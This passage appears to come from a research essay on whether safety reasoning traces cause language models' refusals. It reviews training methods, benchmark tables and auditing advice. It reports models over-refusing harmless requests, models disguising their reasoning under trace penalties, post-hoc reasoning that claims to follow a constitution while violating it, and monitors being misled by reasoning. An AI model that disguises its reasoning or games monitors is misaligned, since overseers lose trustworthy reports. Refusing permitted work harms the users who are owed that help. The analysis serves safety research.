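- effect of new dispositions = R(trained model, old trace) − R(original model, old trace)

Suppose training raises a model's refusals of harmful requests from 30% to 90%. If the original model refuses 85% of them when it answers after the trained model's traces, the new traces are enough to produce most of the improvement. If the trained model refuses 85% of them when it answers after the original model's traces, its new dispositions are enough. Both could be true. This trace-swapping experiment should also include harmless requests and remove any closing verdict, such as "Must refuse", from the traces.

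A second approach is to train another copy of the model on the same requests and answers, but without the reasoning traces. If that copy performed as well as the one trained with them, the traces would have contributed nothing, even as training data.

### What learning from reasoning changes

In ablations of deliberative alignment, OpenAI found that supervising the reasoning process gives the model a strong starting point and that outcome-based reinforcement learning then refines its safety reasoning. Both stages contribute, but either could be improving the model's reasoning traces, its dispositions or both. OpenAI also reports that o1 resists jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. Good guidance should have this effect, but the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

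Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They fine-tuned three base models on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, once with answers alone and once with reasoning before the safety decision. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Model | Trained on | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
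|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answers | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning and answers | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Answers | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reasoning and answers | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answers | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning and answers | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |

Including reasoning in the training data lowered over-refusal in every model and sharply reduced compliance with StrongREJECT requests in two of them. This is good evidence that such reasoning can improve a model's judgement, although it helped much less with WildJailbreak's disguised requests. The researchers detected over-refusal by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed refusals with unusual wording.

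The training also changed how the models process a request. Nguyen and colleagues compared activations on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama and Qwen, the difference peaked in the middle layers after training on answers, but grew gradually through the network after training on reasoning. The disposition account predicts some change of this kind, because the activations come from the prompt. But the change is also compatible with the guidance account, and the comparison can't show whether the models would keep their lower error rates if they skipped the reasoning.

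*Preference optimization*, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, cut WildJailbreak compliance much further without any reasoning, to 21.8% in Llama, 3.4% in Gemma and 18.8% in Qwen. So models can learn to refuse disguised requests without a reasoning trace. But Gemma's over-refusal rate was 31.6%, compared with 0.8% after training on reasoning.

### Unsafe behaviour that survives the training

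A model can learn to write safety reasoning and still behave unsafely. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six chat models with up to 14 billion parameters on policy-based traces from seven reasoning models. This experiment is closer to distillation than to OpenAI's deliberative alignment procedure, which trains a model on traces it generated itself.

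Safer teachers didn't reliably produce safer students. The students were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, students responded safely more than half the time to many of the requests they had failed in a single attempt. The unsafe responses still tended to contain reasoning.

To find where the unsafe responses came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each trained student with the chat model it started from. One measure was the average difference between their next-token probabilities over a prompt and response of L tokens:

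D = (1/L) Σ KL(trained model ‖ original model)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is 0 when they are identical. D tended to be lower for unsafe responses, meaning the trained student's predictions were closer to the original model's. The models' activations at the end of the response were also more similar when the response was unsafe.

From each set of eight responses, the researchers then chose the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. Harmful compliance fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, while choosing at random made almost no difference. After reinforcement learning, the method still reduced harmful compliance by 22% to 48%.

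Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour persists from the original model. If so, the training added a new way of responding without fully replacing the old one, and sampling partly determines which appears. But the original models had not learned to write policy analysis, so they would give a low probability to a response full of it, whether or not the analysis caused the refusal. The method may also just favour refusals, and the researchers did not test it on harmless requests that sound dangerous. They did test its side effects on mathematics and general knowledge, where scores fell by about 8% and 11%.

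### Six methods and two kinds of error

Ri and colleagues applied six published training methods to their four models and measured both error rates on difficult prompts. Each cell of the table gives the harmful compliance rate, then the over-refusal rate, in percent.

| Method | What the model learns from | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
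| STAR-1 | 1,000 borrowed traces grounded in policy | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| SafeKey | Borrowed traces, with extra training on a key safety sentence | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | Traces that assess harm and refuse early | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | The model's own traces, after a filter for safety | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
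| RAPO | Rewards for safety analysis that suits the level of risk | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |
| STAIR | Comparisons between the model's own attempts | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |

None of the 24 combinations of model and method lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, all six methods increased over-refusal. RAPO, for example, cut the model's harmful compliance from 70.6% to 17.7% but raised its over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.9%.

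Some of the trained models became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Before ThinkSafe training, Qwen3-8B refused 13.1% of harmful requests and 6.0% of harmless ones, a gap of 7 points. Afterwards it refused 69.1% and 44.6%, a gap of about 25 points. Part of that gain may come from a general shift towards caution. But after RAPO training, GPT-OSS-20B refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

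GPT-OSS-20B also complied with far more harmful requests after STAR-1 training. OpenAI had already trained it to reason about policy, and imitating another model's traces may have disrupted that training. But Ri and colleagues used each method's original settings for every model, so settings tuned for GPT-OSS-20B might have avoided the damage.

### A model's own traces and borrowed ones

The source of the training traces affected how well a probe could predict refusal from a model's activations at the first token of its reasoning. The probe did about as well as before on models trained on their own traces with ThinkSafe or STAIR, but its AUROC fell by 0.11 on average for models trained on other models' traces with STAR-1 or SafeKey.

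Both kinds of training made the models change stance less often. Training on their own traces reduced both the changes that affected the answer and those that didn't. With borrowed traces, the number of changes that affected the answer stayed about the same, so each remaining change was more likely to affect it.

Training on borrowed traces may therefore make the decision depend more on the reasoning, as the guidance account would predict. But the probe would also become less accurate if the training made the model erratic. STAR-1 and SafeKey also raised GPT-OSS-20B's harmful compliance more than the other methods did, so its decisions on harmful requests did not improve even if its reasoning became more influential.

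How ThinkSafe creates its examples may explain why early predictability persists. For harmful requests, it adds a prompt that steers the model towards refusing, then collects the model's reasoning. The model therefore learns from reasoning it wrote after the outcome had been suggested. R1-ACT's examples go further by declaring an instruction harmful and stating that no further consideration is necessary. Training on such text could teach a model to refuse more often, but gives it little practice at reaching a decision through reasoning.

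### Learning to recover from flawed reasoning

Peng and colleagues found that models often follow another model's unsafe opening, so they designed RECAP, a method that gives models practice in recovering from bad openings.

1. For about half of the safety-related prompts, the researchers insert up to 500 words of flawed reasoning. Harmful requests get reasoning from a weakly aligned model that leans towards compliance. Harmless requests get reasoning from an overcautious model that leans towards refusal.
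2. The model continues the reasoning and answers. It makes 16 attempts at each prompt.
3. A reward model scores only the final answer. Refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one earns a high score.
4. Each attempt's score becomes an advantage, (score − average score) / standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts recover and score 1 while the others score 0, the successful attempts get an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6.
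5. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in unsuccessful ones less likely. It updates only the tokens after the inserted text, so the model doesn't learn to write the flawed opening itself.

The comparison model received ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data without inserted reasoning. The table shows results for two distilled DeepSeek models. The first four rows measure safe answers to harmful requests, and the last two measure helpfulness on harmless requests. Higher is better in every row.

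| Test | Llama-8B, ordinary RL | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, ordinary RL | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| StrongREJECT with a flawed opening | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| FORTRESS, harmful | 68.9 | 86.8 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| XSTest, harmless | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| FORTRESS, harmless | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 97.6 |

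RECAP improved safety on jailbreaks by 12 to 18 points, even though these tests contained no inserted reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the Llama model's helpfulness on XSTest from 90.4 to 78.0, and RECAP avoided this drop. Inserting safe reasoning instead of flawed reasoning during training worked worse than inserting nothing, probably because the model could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given.

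These results are much better than those of the six methods that Ri and colleagues tested, although the two teams used different models and the RECAP study's over-refusal prompts were mostly easier. Zhou and colleagues ran RECAP themselves on two distilled DeepSeek models. Safe answers to harmful SafeChain requests rose from 79.8% to 98.8% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 64.0% to 96.6% in the 14-billion-parameter one. Helpfulness on three over-refusal benchmarks mostly held steady or improved, though the smaller model dropped about 3 points on one. The safety improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on a general increase in refusals.

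### Does RECAP make reasoning decisive?

RECAP could teach a model to reach better decisions through reasoning, or to ignore its earlier reasoning and respond to the request directly. The reward depends only on the answer, so training would reinforce either behavior.

Some evidence suggests that the reasoning plays a larger role. On WildJailbreak, with no text inserted into its reasoning, the RECAP model stopped to reconsider in 74.2% of traces, compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers inserted a flawed opening, 69% of the first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning, so the model wasn't just reacting to the end of the inserted text.

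In one test, a user asked for 3D-printing files and hid the words "bump stocks for AR-15" in circled letters. The model with ordinary training decoded the words and continued looking for files. The RECAP model also decoded them, but then wrote that supplying the designs could be illegal and moved towards refusal. The decoding must have mattered, as in o1's payment-methods example, but the objection may only have reflected a refusal already under way. To find out, researchers would need to sample answers just before and just after the objection, as with the stance changes that Ri and colleagues studied.

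The strongest evidence favours training models to depend less on their reasoning traces. Peng and colleagues replaced the whole trace with flawed reasoning and made the models answer immediately. The RECAP models still gave safe answers to 98.1% and 96.5% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% for models with ordinary training. Because the RECAP models could not correct the flawed reasoning before answering, something other than the trace must have produced most of these refusals, presumably the request itself.

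Figures from Zhou and colleagues support the same conclusion. With a harmful opening, 99.4% of their smaller RECAP model's answers were safe, but only 57.8% of its traces contained a safety-aware sentence, meaning one that objects to the harm. So at least 41.6% of responses gave a safe answer without such a sentence. The same calculation gives at least 34.5% for the original model, so such responses were already common before the training.

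RECAP probably does both. The models write more reconsiderations, and their answers depend less on a bad trace. The second change is useful when an attacker can edit the reasoning, but it might be a drawback if the model also ignores good reasoning. When Peng and colleagues replaced the whole trace, they tested only flawed reasoning. A further test could take alarming but harmless requests that the model normally refuses, and replace the trace with a sound explanation of why the request is harmless. If the model still refused, it would have become less responsive to reasons in general.

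### Rewarding the trace as well

Zhou and colleagues object that RECAP rewards only the answer and so leaves the trace unsupervised. They argue that a model that can't detect harm in its own reasoning can't reliably refuse harmful requests. Their method, SARA, keeps RECAP's flawed openings but also rewards the reasoning. For harmful requests, the reward is

reward = ½ × trace safety × (1 − k/N) + ½ × answer safety

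where k is the number of sentences before the first safety-aware one, and N is the total number of sentences in the trace. If there is no such sentence, k equals N and the trace earns nothing. For harmless requests, only the helpfulness of the answer counts.

When the trace and answer are both perfectly safe, the reward is 1 if the model objects in its first sentence, 0.75 if it objects halfway through, and 0.5 if it never objects. The researchers want models to recognise harm early, but this reward also penalises a model that needs time to understand the request, such as one that must decode a cipher before judging its contents. A model could also raise its reward by padding the trace after its objection. If four sentences come before the objection, (1 − k/N) is 0.5 in an 8-sentence trace and 0.9 in a 40-sentence one.

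Zhou and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model with different rewards to see what each part of the reward contributes. The first three columns of results are for StrongREJECT with a harmful opening, and the last is for SafeChain without one. All figures are percentages.

| Reward for harmful requests | Traces that object to the harm | Safe answers | Trace and answer agree | Safe answers, SafeChain |
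|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer safety only (RECAP) | 57.8 | 99.4 | 70.9 | 98.8 |
| Trace safety only | 64.2 | 99.4 | 84.4 | 97.4 |
| Early objection only | 71.6 | 93.3 | 81.5 | 87.4 |
| All three (SARA) | 75.1 | 97.4 | 85.3 | 95.4 |

SARA made the traces and answers agree more often when the reasoning began badly, but its answers were slightly less safe. On SafeChain, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.2% to 4.6%, and agreement was almost unchanged. On OR-Bench, a difficult over-refusal test, this model was much more helpful with SARA (91.2) than with RECAP (67.0). The 14-billion-parameter model was slightly more helpful with RECAP (99.6) than with SARA (96.8).

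Rewarding only the safety of the trace produced as many safe answers on StrongREJECT as rewarding the answer itself. The guidance account would explain this, since better reasoning would lead to better answers. But the training could also have changed a disposition that affects both the trace and the answer. The model rewarded only for objecting early had more traces with objections than RECAP, but its answers were less safe, so writing objections in the trace evidently isn't enough to make the answers safe.

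### The risk of teaching acceptable reasoning

The main argument against rewarding traces is that a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues found that models can learn to disguise their reasoning when training penalizes the content of their traces. If a SARA model learned to insert objections because the judge checks for them, those objections would become a less reliable sign of the model's decision.

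SARA's results can't rule this out. The judge that rewards objections during training also counts them in the evaluation, so a higher count partly measures how well the model learned to satisfy that judge. Greater agreement between trace and answer doesn't rule it out either, because a model could produce a safe-looking trace and a safe answer independently. Deleting the objection and resampling the rest of the response would test whether the objection has any effect.

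But rewarding only answers doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used preferences to train a small Llama model towards particular behaviours, such as complying with harmful requests or choosing safe options over risky ones. They then gave the model a written constitution that called for the opposite. As training progressed, the model increasingly violated the constitution while claiming to follow it.

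In one example, a model trained to choose the safe option was given a constitution that called for maximizing the potential payoff. Offered either a certain benefit or a gamble with a chance of hidden treasure, it chose the certain benefit and argued that certainty was itself the highest potential reward. A model trained to take risks chose the gamble under the opposite constitution, and also found a way to dismiss its principles.

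In these cases, the model seems to have chosen according to its trained disposition and then adapted its policy analysis to fit the choice. In the choice tasks, the prompt encouraged this by asking for the model's preferred answer before asking it to go through the principles. Howe and Carroll still found a meaningful increase in such reasoning without that step. The experiment deliberately set training against the written rules, whereas deliberative alignment is meant to make them match. When they do match, post-hoc reasoning would be much harder to notice, because the rule the model cites would agree with its decision anyway.

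OpenAI's method is a compromise between rewarding reasoning traces and rewarding answers. OpenAI supervises the reasoning when selecting examples for the model to imitate, but describes the later reinforcement learning as outcome-based. This gives the model examples of good policy analysis with less pressure to produce whatever text a judge scores highly.

### What this means for auditors

A post-hoc trace can help an auditor predict what a model is about to do, since a model that writes "Must refuse" usually refuses. It is a poor basis for judging why the model acts as it does or whether it will follow the same rule in another case. For example, if a model cites a rule against illicit behaviour when it refuses to help with a drug laboratory, that doesn't show that it would behave differently if the developer changed the rule.

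To find out whether a stated reason caused a decision, the auditor has to change something and see whether the decision changes. One way is to alter the fact the cited rule depends on while keeping the rest of the request the same. If the model makes the same decision but cites a different rule, the reason it first cited probably didn't cause the decision.

Reading the reasoning can also make an auditor's judgement worse. Howe and Carroll used a small monitoring model to judge whether the trained model's answers followed the constitution. In a few cases, the monitor correctly rejected an answer that clearly violated the constitution when it saw the answer alone, but accepted the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. It therefore seems sensible to judge the answer before reading the reasoning.

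Monitors for motivated reasoning are also hard to calibrate. Howe and Carroll's monitor missed about 20% of such reasoning with one prompt and probably flagged a lot of genuine reasoning with another. After one round of training on one task, it rated only 45% of responses as mostly genuine or better, even though the model still followed the constitution almost 60% of the time.

Auditors should look especially for assumptions in a model's reasoning that the user never supplied. Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that after harmless training in mathematics or programming, models sometimes invent innocent explanations for harmful requests and then comply. An auditor can check such an assumption against the prompt even without knowing whether it caused the model to comply or was only an excuse.

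Auditors also need to know how the developer trained the model. An objection to harm is more informative if the model was not rewarded for writing it, and if training penalized the harmful reasoning an auditor is looking for, finding little of it is less reassuring. Developers could report whether their reward models had access to the reasoning traces, and could keep at least one monitor out of training so that the model cannot learn what passes it.
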